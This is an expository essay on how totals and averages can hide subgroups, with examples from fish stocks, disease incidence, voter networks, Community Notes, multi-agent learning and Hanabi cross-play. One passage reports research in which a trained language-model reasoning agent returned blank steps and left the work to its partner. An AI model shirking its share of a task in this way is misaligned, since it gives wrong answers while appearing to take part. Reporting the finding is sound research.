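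They instead draw a network in which each place is a point and a line joins two places whose populations fluctuate together. They mapped outbreaks of the gypsy moth, now usually called the spongy moth, this way across 63 grid squares of the northeastern United States from 1975 to 2014. As a null model, they generated 1,000 random networks in which nearby squares were more likely to be linked, as in the real data. If two squares in the real network were both linked to a third, they were also linked to each other 73 percent of the time, more often than in any of the random networks. Distance alone could not explain such tight groups. A separate clustering analysis found one group mostly near the coast, with outbreaks every four to five years, and another mostly inland, where cycles of eight to ten years were stronger.

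Lyme disease in the United States is a clearer case of two opposed blocs. Ali, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Opposing Patterns of Spatial Synchrony in Lyme Disease Incidence*, compared yearly case rates in 416 counties from 2000 to 2018, after removing long-term trends. An algorithm that stops dividing a network when further splits lack statistical support found two groups, one of 235 counties, mainly in the upper Midwest, and one of 181, mainly in the Northeast. The median correlation was 0.26 between counties in the same group and −0.06 between counties in different groups. The two groups' average rates correlated at −0.43, so one region tended to peak when the other was low.

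Opposed swings like these partly cancel in a national total. From about 2014, however, the two regions seemed to move more closely together. If that continues, the national total will swing more from year to year even if neither region becomes more variable, and health officials would have no reason to expect this from past totals. Identifying the groups doesn't explain why their counties move together, and weather, forest cover, poverty and public awareness together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in synchrony across all the counties.

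Butterfly populations in Finland have also become more synchronised over time. *Long-term metapopulation study of the Glanville fritillary butterfly (Melitaea cinxia)* measures synchrony by adding up the growth and decline of all regions and taking the absolute value of the total. This index was often small in the 1990s because some regions grew while others shrank, and it rose over the following years. It would also be small if no region had changed. *Insights Into Spatial Synchrony Enabled by Long-Term Data* adds that synchrony rose most between neighbouring populations of this butterfly, whereas in two species of marine plankton it rose most between distant ones. Groupings based on which populations rise and fall together can therefore become outdated.

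### Northern cod

Fisheries managers use totals to decide how much fishing to allow. The main one is *spawning stock biomass*, the estimated weight of all the fish in a stock that are mature enough to breed. Another common indicator is the catch rate, the amount caught for a given amount of fishing.

Catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, a problem known as *hyperstability*. Suppose 10,000 tonnes of fish are spread evenly over ten grounds. Boats remove 6,000 tonnes, and the remaining fish gather on the four best grounds at the old density. Crews who know where to go will catch as much per hour as before, although 60 percent of the fish are gone. A research survey that tows nets at random across all ten grounds would find six empty.

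Northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador lost local populations in much this way. According to earlier research summarised in *Connectivity, persistence, and loss of high abundance areas of a recovering marine fish population* (Boudreau, Shackell and colleagues, 2017), fishing crews sought out dense concentrations of cod and ended up targeting separate spawning areas, and subpopulations disappeared. Managers were working at a much larger scale than the subpopulations.

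*The Potential for Spatial Distribution Indices to Signal Thresholds in Marine Fish Biomass* (Reuchlin-Hugenholtz, Shackell and Hutchings, 2015) describes a 1996 analysis by Hutchings that sorted research survey tows by the weight of cod caught. Tows of more than 500 kg, the top 2 to 3 percent, became rarer before the stock collapsed. Estimates of spawning biomass often use the average catch per tow, which can obscure such a loss.

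Pedersen, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*, traced what happened next using surveys from 1981 to 2013, which averaged 421 tows a year. They date the start of the cod collapse to 1990. In 1992 Canada banned fishing for northern cod, initially for two years, but the ban was still in force in 2017. The combined biomass of the 30 bottom-living species they studied reached its lowest point in 1994.

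By 2013 cod had regained 17 percent of its lost biomass according to the survey. The true figure is probably lower, because the survey switched in 1995 to a finer net that catches more fish. The 17 percent figure also does not show that the recovery was uneven. Cod again dominated the central part of the shelf but not the north, where it had been most dominant before the collapse.

The loss of dense concentrations, the heavy fishing and the dates of the collapse are well established, but the causes are harder to separate. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the collapse to decades of overfishing. Pedersen and colleagues also point to a long spell of unusually cold water and a shortage of the small fish that cod eat. They found that species with little commercial value declined at the same time as cod, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be the cold, but it could also be fishing,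 since bottom trawls also kill unwanted fish and almost no records of that catch survive from the period. Stocks also did not grow much when fishing fell and the water warmed again.

It is also unclear how much the loss of dense areas contributed to the collapse and how much it was a symptom, because a shrinking stock may contract towards its best habitat anyway. The northern cod case is closer to a practical failure than the simulated flocks are, because managers used stock-wide figures to manage a real stock. Hyperstable catch rates explain how those figures could have led managers to allow too much fishing in the 1980s, but they do not prove that this happened.

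Totals can also change before the mix of species does. Combined biomass began to fall in the mid to late 1980s, while the mix of species stayed much the same until 1990. An aggregate measure of synchrony between species rose during the 1980s, but Pedersen and colleagues identified the rise as a sign of the collapse only in hindsight.

### A growing halibut stock with shrinking local areas

Atlantic halibut, a large flatfish, has a longer history of the same kind. Boudreau and colleagues recount that American crews began fishing for it off Massachusetts in the 1830s. The crews moved to new grounds to keep up their catch rates as they emptied the old ones, and by 1866 they had reached the Davis Strait, near Greenland. Halibut in American waters have never fully recovered.

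In Canada, halibut numbers and landings have increased since the 2000s. Boudreau and colleagues mapped young halibut using about 75,000 survey tows from 1978 to 2013. Two areas with many young fish persisted throughout, but two others in the northeast dwindled even as the total rose. Numbers rose and fell together over distances of about 250 km, while the management area spans about 2,000 km. The two lasting areas overlap with places closed to fishing for all or part of the year, which may have protected them. The dwindling areas warrant a closer look, but they don't prove that a population has been lost, because the model could not establish whether the halibut form separate populations.

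### Which spatial measures gave a warning

Reuchlin-Hugenholtz and colleagues tested whether measures of where fish are could add information beyond spawning biomass. They used yearly surveys of ten stocks from nine species on the Scotian Shelf off Nova Scotia. The measures covered the area each stock occupied, how concentrated the fish were, and the number of tows with high, medium, low or zero catches.

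The frequency of dense tows was the most useful measure. It was related to spawning biomass in nine of the ten stocks, all except haddock. In six of them (two cod stocks, American plaice, redfish, white hake and silver hake), the frequency of dense tows at first fell faster than spawning biomass. Below a certain level, each further loss of dense tows went with a larger drop in biomass.

The area occupied was much less sensitive. The table compares the two measures for cod on the western Scotian Shelf, using the team's fitted curves. "Dense" means the top 10 percent of tows that caught any cod, and each figure is a percentage of that measure's highest recorded value.

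| Spawning biomass | Dense tows | Area occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 83% |
| 20% | 9% | 58% |

A manager looking only at a map of where cod were present would therefore have seen them in more than half of their former range after 80 percent of the spawning biomass was gone. The area a stock occupies may be more useful during a recovery, because it tended to increase before spawning biomass did in the two cod stocks and in winter flounder.

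Measures of concentration were hard to interpret because the same change could accompany growing spawning biomass in one species and shrinking biomass in another. As spawning biomass grew, western cod spread out more evenly, while American plaice and white hake became more concentrated.

Evidence of advance warning was limited. In the two cod stocks, changes in dense tows best matched changes in spawning biomass a year later. But for eastern cod, the match was also strong at other lags, including some at which biomass changed first. For American plaice, the best match was with biomass six years later, but the team thought it more likely that the two changed together. The measures were also not fully independent of spawning biomass, because stock assessments use some of the same survey tows. Dense tows are therefore a promising addition to spawning biomass, but they are not yet a dependable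 early warning for every stock.

### When separate assessments add up to the same total

A total can be right even when it hides subpopulations. *Testing spatial heterogeneity with stock assessment models* (Jardim, Eero and colleagues, 2018) compared one assessment of a whole stock with the sum of separate assessments of its parts. It used simulated fish based loosely on cod and sardine in 252 scenarios, each repeated 250 times. When the parts were independent and similarly productive, the sum was close to the single assessment. When many fish moved from one area to the other as they aged, the two results differed. Weak or moderate movement was hard to detect, and large differences in productivity could look much the same.

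They then divided North Sea cod into three possible subpopulations and used data from 2003 to 2013. The single and combined estimates of spawning biomass were similar in most years, though they differed more from 2007 to 2010. Estimates for Atlantic sardine also agreed closely until 2013 and 2014, when the single estimate kept falling and the combined one began to rise.

Jardim and colleagues treat such agreement as evidence that the subpopulations are largely separate, so a correct total can still hide them. The separate assessments also showed something the total could not, which is that most of the sharp drop in fishing pressure on the stock's older fish after 2010 came from two of the three areas. A manager could use the single assessment to estimate how much cod the North Sea holds, but would need the separate ones to decide where to reduce fishing.

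Those assessments take more work and are less precise. Scientists had to go back to the original samples, make new assumptions about which catches came from where, and drop the earliest years of data. The combined estimates were also more uncertain because they came from three fitted models instead of one. Several earlier studies had found little or no advantage in assessment models that include movement between areas. Jardim and colleagues still advise managers to track subpopulations, even where the same fishing rules suit them all, because if few fish move between areas, a depleted population may not be replenished by its neighbours.

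## Voting networks: balanced averages with unequal influence

People often check how others plan to vote before they decide. If each person sees only part of the group, the polls they see can be balanced on average while most voters see the same party ahead. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) studied how this can happen between parties of equal size. Their term *information gerrymandering* comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wins a disproportionate number of seats.

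### The voter game

Each game had 24 players, 12 in a yellow party and 12 in a purple one. For four minutes, players could change their voting intentions while watching a live poll of a few other players. They knew the poll covered only part of the group.

If a party's final share of the vote exceeded 60 percent, each of its members earned 2 units and each opponent earned 0.5. If neither party exceeded 60 percent, the game ended in deadlock and nobody earned anything. A player whose party seemed sure to lose could therefore earn more by switching sides than by holding out. About half of the players switched when their poll showed the other party heading for a win, according to an MIT News article, *How "information gerrymandering" influences voters*. In other situations, players almost always backed their own party.

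Stewart and colleagues measured each player's exposure with a score called *influence assortment*, a. If Δ is the share of a player's poll that belongs to the player's own party, then:

a = Δ if Δ is at least 1/2, and a = −(1 − Δ) otherwise

A player who sees two allies and one opponent scores 0.67, and one who sees one ally and two opponents scores −0.67. The score changes sign when allies make up half of the players seen, because the model assumes that the majority a player sees strongly influences that player's vote. The printed formula gives an evenly split poll a score of 0.5, but the paper treats such polls as having no assortment. The *influence gap* is one party's average score minus the other's.

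### Equal links, unequal power

Suppose there are six yellow and six purple players. Each sees three others and appears in three polls, so everyone has the same number of links. All 12 start out backing their own party.

| Players | Yellow members in each poll | Purple members in each poll | Influence assortment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 yellow | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 purple | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 3 purple | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

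The 12 polls contain 18 yellow entries and 18 purple ones, so the average poll is 50 percent yellow. But nine of the 12 players see a yellow majority. Every yellow entry helps form a majority of two to one, the smallest possible in a poll of three. Twelve of the 18 purple entries are wasted, because nine are in polls with a yellow majority and three add a third purple vote where two would have been enough. The average influence assortment is 0.67 for yellow and 0.17 for purple, a gap of 0.5.

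If the links were fair, with every player seeing two allies and one opponent, the average poll would still be 50 percent yellow, but the gap would be zero.

Stewart and colleagues recruited 2,520 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and tested five arrangements. In the arrangement that favoured a single party, the influence gap was also 0.5. Two others included *zealot bots*, programs that always backed the same party.

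| Arrangement | Average vote share | Games in which a party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Links favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Both parties see mostly allies | 51% | 15% |
| Six bots favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% | 0% |

The vote shares are for the favoured party, or for yellow if neither party was favoured. Links that favoured one party gave it an average of 57 percent of the vote and as much as 67 percent in a single game. That party also won significantly more often than its opponent. The bots shifted the vote less, and the lead in wins for the party they favoured was not statistically significant.

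The average vote share also hid deadlock. It was close to 50 percent both when polls were balanced and when each party saw mostly allies, but the share of games with a winner was 55 percent in the first case and 15 percent in the second. A party at a disadvantage can restore the balance by exposing its members to more of their own side, but if both parties do this, they are more likely to get nothing.

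Stewart and colleagues then simulated larger networks in which a few members had far more influence than the rest, as is common on social networks (including Moltbook, a network of AI agents with a small active core). The links could shift the vote by up to 40 percent between parties of equal size, and could give a majority of votes to a party half the size of its rival. The influence gap still predicted the outcome when the team made a random 20 percent of players refuse all compromise. Across simulations in which the larger party had 50 to 80 percent of the members, the gap explained at least 40 percent of the variation in vote share.

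### How far the voting results extend

The players had little at stake. They received $1 for taking part plus a small bonus, and their party was a colour assigned at random. Real voters have loyalties and beliefs about policy, which might make them less willing to switch. The researchers left these out to isolate the effect of the network. David Rand, one of the team, told MIT News that they hoped others would study the effects in real networks.

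The researchers measured influence gaps in real political networks. Based on which members sponsored bills together, they found significant gaps between governing and non-governing parties in six of the eight European legislative chambers they examined. They also found gaps in online political discussions before American elections, which favoured Republicans in the 2004 and 2010 data and Democrats in the 2016 data. Many of these gaps were large enough to shift the vote by more than 10 percent in the model. But sponsoring a bill together is different from seeing a colleague's voting intention, and the researchers did not show that the gaps changed any real vote.

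A more serious objection comes from *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (2022), which added two features of real social networks to the simulations, communities of like-minded voters and the rewiring of links. When the parties began with equal support, the influence gap no longer correlated with the final vote. The experiment still shows that the arrangement of links can sway a group, but the gap may not reliably predict which side benefits. It is the difference between two party-wide averages, so it can hide differences between communities within a party.

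It is also hard to guarantee in advance that a network will not mislead its members. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* relates the voter game to the *majority illusion*, in which the majority people see around them differs from the majority in the whole group. An observer who knows every vote and link can easily count the misled voters. But deciding whether some pattern of votes could mislead, say, 60 percent of a network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

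### Networks with the same assortativity

Analysts often summarise how strongly like links to like with the *assortativity coefficient*:

assortativity = (s − e) / (1 − e)

Here s is the share of links that join two members of the same type, and e is the share expected if the links were rewired at random while each type kept its total number of link ends. The coefficient is 1 when all links join members of the same type, 0 when mixing is no different from chance, and negative when unlike members link more often than chance would predict. (Papers often write it as r, but it is unrelated to global order.)

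The coefficient is useful for comparing types of networks. *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks* reports that well-connected members tend to link to one another in social networks, but to poorly connected members in technological and biological ones.

The coefficient is the same for the fair and unfair versions of the 12-player game. In both, 24 of the 36 links join members of the same party, and random links would do so half the time, so the coefficient is (24/36 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

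*Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte, 2017) demonstrates the general problem with five networks. Each had 40 nodes of two types and 160 links, of which 80 joined nodes of the same type, so the coefficient was 0 in all five. In one network, the types mixed at random in every region. In the others, some regions had more links between nodes of the same type, and others had more between nodes of different types. In an extreme case, half the nodes could link only to their own type and the other half only to the opposite type, and the coefficient would still be 0.

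To detect such differences, Peel and colleagues calculated a separate coefficient for each node. They imagined a walker who starts at the node, follows a random link at each step, and sometimes jumps back to the start. They weighted each link by how often the walker crosses it. If the walker jumps back very often, the result depends almost entirely on the node's immediate neighbours, which may be too few for a reliable estimate. If the walker never jumps back, the result is the ordinary coefficient for the whole network. They averaged over all possible rates of jumping back to avoid choosing one.

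They applied the method to Facebook friendships at 100 American universities, from when only those universities had access to the site. At Dartmouth, Wesleyan, Wellesley and Haverford, the coefficient for living in the same dormitory was about 0.13, but the distribution of local values differed at each. In all four, the students with the highest local values were mostly in their first year and belonged to a community with fewer ties to the rest of the university. The overall coefficient hides how much more dormitories mattered to new students' friendships than to other students'.

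Local values also need a null model. Peel and colleagues rewired each network at random while preserving every node's type and number of links, and the overall coefficient. The four universities had more students with high local values than the rewired networks did. But when the researchers grouped species in a Weddell Sea food web by metabolism, even the rewired versions had two distinct clusters of local values. The clusters arose because most of the species were plants, so they were not enough to show that the species mixed in two different ways.

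### Tension on the bridges between modules

Links also matter when a group has to agree on a direction. In the model by Colombo and colleagues, some members prefer direction A, some prefer B and the rest have no preference. Some groups in the model consist of two tightly connected *modules* joined by a few links, or *bridges*. Colombo and colleagues define *fragmentation* as low global order combined with high order inside each module.

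If two modules of 50 agents head in directions 120 degrees apart, and the agents in each are perfectly aligned, global order is 0.5 and order within each module is 1. An operator has to know which agents belong to each module to measure the order within it.

Before a group splits, its modules may turn towards different options while the group as a whole still appears undecided between A and B. Colombo and colleagues measure this disagreement with *bridge tension*, the largest difference in heading across any link between the modules. Suppose one module turns 10 degrees towards A and the other turns 10 degrees towards B. The bridge tension is 20 degrees, but the two turns cancel, so the group is still equally aligned with A and B. If each module turns 30 degrees instead, the tension rises to 60 degrees and global order falls from 0.98 to 0.87, but the overall decision stays the same.

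A bridge can sustain a compromise only up to a certain level of disagreement. In the model, the pull between two linked agents is strongest when their headings differ by 90 degrees and weakens beyond that, so the compromise can disappear abruptly as the preferred directions move further apart. In simulations, the modules' headings jumped apart at this point and came back together only after the conflict had fallen well below the level at which they had separated.

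Members without a preference can delay the visible split because they resist rapid turning without favouring either direction. The group can therefore stay near its old compromise, and look united, for some time after the conflict has become too great for the bridges to keep that compromise stable.

The case for bridge tension as an early warning rests on this theory, because Colombo and colleagues did not test it as an alarm or measure its false alarm rate. They also kept the links fixed and drew the boundary of the fragmented state only schematically. Their robot data could not show whether bridge tension works as a warning, because the records from ten runs with 100 small robots contained only the number signalling for each of two sites. The runs differed most from one another at about step 305, but a typical run reached a clear preference at about step 300, so the difference between runs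 gave no advance warning. An operator with a single swarm could not have compared runs anyway.

### How Community Notes replaced an average

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version, called Birdwatch, recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". A large faction could get a note past that threshold without support from anyone else.

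A team at Twitter replaced it with a *bridging* algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

"Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is compared with others. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n, and their product is positive when they match. The note's score, i_n, is the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint do not explain. The algorithm estimates all these values from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

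Suppose 50 people rate two notes. Forty have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have +1, and μ + i_u is 0.40 for all 50.

| Note | "Helpful" from the 40 | "Helpful" from the 10 | Overall | Viewpoint f_n | Score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad appeal | 36 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| One-sided | 40 (100%) | 5 (50%) | 90% | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The formula reproduces the one-sided note's ratings as 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.00 for the larger group and 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.50 for the smaller. Both notes would have passed the 84 percent rule, but only the one with broad appeal meets the current minimum score of 0.40. A note must also have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 and meet some further conditions.

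The example leaves out the algorithm's deliberate bias towards caution. When the algorithm fits the formula to the ratings, it penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and gives low scores to notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With k ratings, the broad note's score becomes 0.50 × k/(k + 8.97), which is 0.42 with 50 ratings but 0.26 with ten. The note needs 36 ratings to qualify.

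Wojcik and colleagues compared the bridging algorithm with the old rule in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the reduction was 22 percent. Democrats found the new algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten. The team had used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the results may overstate its advantage. In a later survey, which included notes with scores too low for publication, the reduction was 26 percent.

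### Slow publication and vulnerability to hostile raters

Laprevotte cites studies in which visible notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. But X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's audience has usually already seen it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30 percent of the 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared as their status changed.

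A note may go unpublished because it is bad or because it received too few ratings, and the low publication rate does not distinguish between the two. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every main condition except the minimum score. About a third would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had, but 44 percent of the older notes in this position received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that ratings per note fell by 35 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of notes submitted rose 1.59-fold. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that posts that are harder to fact-check are also less likely to get a published note, so the system may be weakest where readers most need help.

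A small group of hostile raters could also block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note was. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones unpublished. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it left more than 40 percent unpublished, even when every rater was honest. Alexander Stewart, who led the voter game study, was a co-author.

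Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked down any note they thought good enough to publish. The algorithm's filter, which removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, worked well while there were few hostile raters. Once about 12 percent of raters were consistently hostile, they shifted the consensus itself, and the filter stopped catching them. After that, every note published in the simulation was unhelpful. These results depend on assumptions about how people rate and do not show that anyone has manipulated ratings this way on X. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for its own platforms, has nevertheless concluded that the system is too slow and too open to manipulation to extend to more countries, according to Laprevotte.

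Laprevotte proposes evaluating each note on eight measures rather than a single score. These include the support, opposition and number of ratings from each side. Subject to some safeguards, the rule publishes a note if the note's evidence is at least as strong on all eight measures as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 35,945 that X had not, and a sample of raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. But it missed about a quarter of the notes that X published, and for notes that both published, it was typically only 0.9 hours faster.

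## Team reward and merged code: scores that do not show who contributed

Community Notes records who gave each rating, so its algorithm can take raters' viewpoints into account. Teams of AI programs often learn from a score that doesn't show who contributed to it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several programs learn this way side by side, and their designers often give them all the same *team reward*, such as the number of goals their side scores.

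### The lazy agent

Team reward can rise while one agent contributes very little. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and give the example of two programs learning to play football together. If one becomes the better scorer, the team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. The team then scores more, but the weaker player stops improving.

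"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" tests agents on a game called Fetch, in which two agents carry items back from the far side of a maze. The team earns 3 points when either agent picks up an item and 5 when either brings one home. A team with 80 points has therefore made ten trips, but each agent may have made five or one may have made all ten. The agents can't always tell who earned a reward either, because each sees only a small area around itself and may be rewarded for something its partner did out of sight.

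*Value decomposition* tries to divide the credit:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Q is the reward the team can expect from now on, h₁ is what agent 1 has seen and done so far, and a₁ is an action it could take next. A neural network learns the two parts, one for each agent, by making their sum predict the team reward. Since each part depends on only one agent's history, a reward tends to show up in the part for the agent whose history predicts it. In Fetch, an agent's part rose just before that agent delivered an item.

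Across seven tasks, agents trained this way did much better than agents that learned directly from the team reward. But the lazy agent problem reappeared in a hard version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor. The problem went away when both agents used the same network, because one agent could no longer learn while the other stood idle.

The two parts are still not a reliable record of who contributed, because adding 10 to one and subtracting 10 from the other changes neither the sum nor the agents' choices. Counting the points each agent scores can also mislead. In another of the games, Checkers, a wall of lemons separates two agents from some apples. The first agent scores 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the second scores only 1 and −1. The team does best if the second agent clears a path by eating lemons and leaves the apples to the first. The second agent's total is then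 negative, even though clearing the path makes the team's high score possible.

A better measure of an agent's contribution compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned if that agent had acted differently. Sunehag and colleagues point out that this can be impractical because it requires knowing the whole system's state.

Lazy agents also occur among language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined pairs in which one agent directs the thinking and the other does the reasoning. After joint training, the reasoning agent often returned blank steps and left the work to its partner, which led to wrong answers. The researchers detected this by measuring how much each agent's steps changed the reasoning that followed. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies reduced the problem but did not remove it.

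### Efficiency, equality and peace in a shared orchard

Agents that earn separate rewards can also be hard to judge by their total reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 agents in a simulated orchard, where each earned a reward for every apple it collected. At each step, a missing apple had a 10 percent chance of reappearing if more than four others remained nearby, a 1 percent chance if one or two did, and no chance if none did. A patch stripped bare therefore stayed bare until the game ended after 1,000 steps. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps.

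Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track such a group, so they used four:

Efficiency: U = (Σ R_i) / T

Equality: E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ R_i)

Sustainability: S = (Σ t_i) / N

Peace: P = N − (total time-out steps) / T

N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in a game, R_i is agent i's total reward, and t_i is the average time at which it collected its apples. Each measure is an average over many games. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and 1/N when one agent takes everything. Sustainability is low when agents strip the orchard early. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it is 9 if 12 agents each spend a quarter of the game in time-out.

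At the start of training, the agents moved at random and efficiency was close to its eventual peak. As they got better at finding apples, they began to deplete the orchard. Efficiency fell sharply after about 900 games, and at its lowest the agents collected less than half as many apples as at the start. It began to recover at about game 1,500, eventually rising slightly above its original level, because the agents had learned to knock one another out of play. With fewer agents eating at any moment, the apples could regrow. Efficiency was therefore much the same early and late in training, although the agents had gone from largely ignoring one another to constant conflict.

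The highest average reward also came with inequality. Perolat and colleagues tested mixtures of agents that used the beam and agents that did not. Late in training, average reward was highest when seven agents did not use the beam and the rest did. But in every mixture, the agents that used it earned more than those that did not, so even the group with the highest average was divided into richer and poorer subgroups. That group was also unstable, because any agent not using the beam could earn more by using it. If all the agents used the beam, none would have this advantage, but the average reward would be lower.

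Outcomes were less equal when the orchard had walled regions with a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. Early learners didn't have this advantage when the same apples grew in regions with more entrances or no walls. On one map, where the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster, the other agents never caught up.

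Even total reward and equality together do not show how a group is divided. Suppose 12 agents collect 1,320 apples. In one group, six agents collect 220 each and six collect none. In another, one agent collects 770 and the other 11 collect 50 each. Equality is 0.5 in both groups, but the first has two subgroups of equal size and the second has one dominant agent.

### Cross-play between separately trained agents

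Agents that learn together often develop conventions, so a good score with a familiar partner does not show whether they can work with anyone else. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose option 1, 2 or 3. They earn 2 points if both choose 1 or both choose 2, but lose 2 if one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2. If either chooses 3, they earn 1. Agents trained together to earn as much as possible will settle on 1 or on 2, and nothing in the rules favours either. A pair that has settled on 1 scores 2, but an agent from that pair scores −2 with a partner that has settled on 2.

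In *self-play*, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, researchers pair agents from separate training runs and record each pair's score in a table called a cross-play matrix. They usually report the average.

Suppose three of six agents have learned one convention and the other three have learned another. Pairs that share a convention score 24, and mixed pairs score 4. Of the 15 possible pairs, six share a convention and nine do not, so the average is (6 × 24 + 9 × 4)/15 = 12. The average would also be 12 if every pair scored 12.

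The difference matters when assigning partners. If every pair scores 12, dividing the six agents into three pairs gives a combined score of 36. If the agents follow two conventions, the combined score is 52 when only one pair is mixed and 12 when all three are.

The conventions are easy to find in the matrix. If the six agents are divided correctly, the average score within the groups is six times the average between them. Any other division into two groups of three gives a ratio of 0.83. The spread of the scores would also show that pairs differ, but not which agents belong to each group.

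### Conventions in Hanabi

Researchers often study cross-play with Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and they give one another a limited number of hints about colour or number. Experienced partners use conventions that give hints extra meaning. For example, hinting at a card's number can mean "play this now".

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods: the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) alone, SAD with each of two additions, and SAD with both. The first addition, Other-Play, randomly relabels the card colours during training so that agents cannot depend on a private meaning for, say, blue. The second is an extra task in which agents predict whether a card is playable.

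| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, 12 agents | Cross-play without the worst agent | Worst agent with the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 | 0.0 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 | 0.5 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 | 0.5 |
| SAD and both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 | 20.0 |

Self-play scores were almost identical, so they did not show that most SAD agents were useless as partners for one another. The cross-play averages also hid subgroups. Of the 12 agents trained with card prediction, 11 averaged 21.09 together and the twelfth scored almost nothing with any of them, but the overall average of 17.65 suggests that all 12 were moderately compatible. Among the agents trained with Other-Play alone, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks developed different strategies.

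Five years later, Forkel and colleagues found equally large gaps with another standard training method. In two-player Hanabi, its agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. In four-player games, they averaged 24.59 and 0.31. The two-player cross-play average came from 12 ordered pairings, and its standard error of 1.89 implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 across pairings. The average therefore combined some good partnerships with some very poor ones.

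Rewarding agents more strongly for keeping their choices random during training nearly closed the gap between cross-play and self-play, because it discouraged them from settling on arbitrary conventions. After training, each agent took the action it rated most likely. The two-player cross-play score rose to 24.45, compared with 24.48 in self-play. The method failed in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where enough randomness to make the agents compatible also prevented them from learning to play well.

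A high cross-play average can also mislead if all the agents tested belong to the same faction. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested agents trained with this extra randomness. The agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play with one another, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. The bot is a competent player, since it scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. If three of these agents and three copies of the bot formed one pool, the average over all 15 pairs would be 11.7, close to the 12 in the invented example.

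Chirra and colleagues also had language models write and test programs that play Hanabi. The programs worked much better with the bot when the models were given a written description of the human conventions, and the average score for Claude Fable 5.1's programs rose from 14.87 to 20.25. The best results came from training a neural network to play well while imitating one of these programs. A version based on GPT-6 Astra's program scored 24.14 in cross-play with networks of the same kind and 21.97 with the bot. Developers can therefore fix incompatible conventions, but they first have to test with partners that use a different convention.

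A cross-play score also depends on which agents are in each team. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) explains that a three-player team can have two copies of one agent plus one other agent, or three different agents, and that the second is harder. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports separate scores for play with a "Color Bot" and a "Rank Bot" to avoid mixing rival styles of hint.

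### Diversity scores can hide clusters

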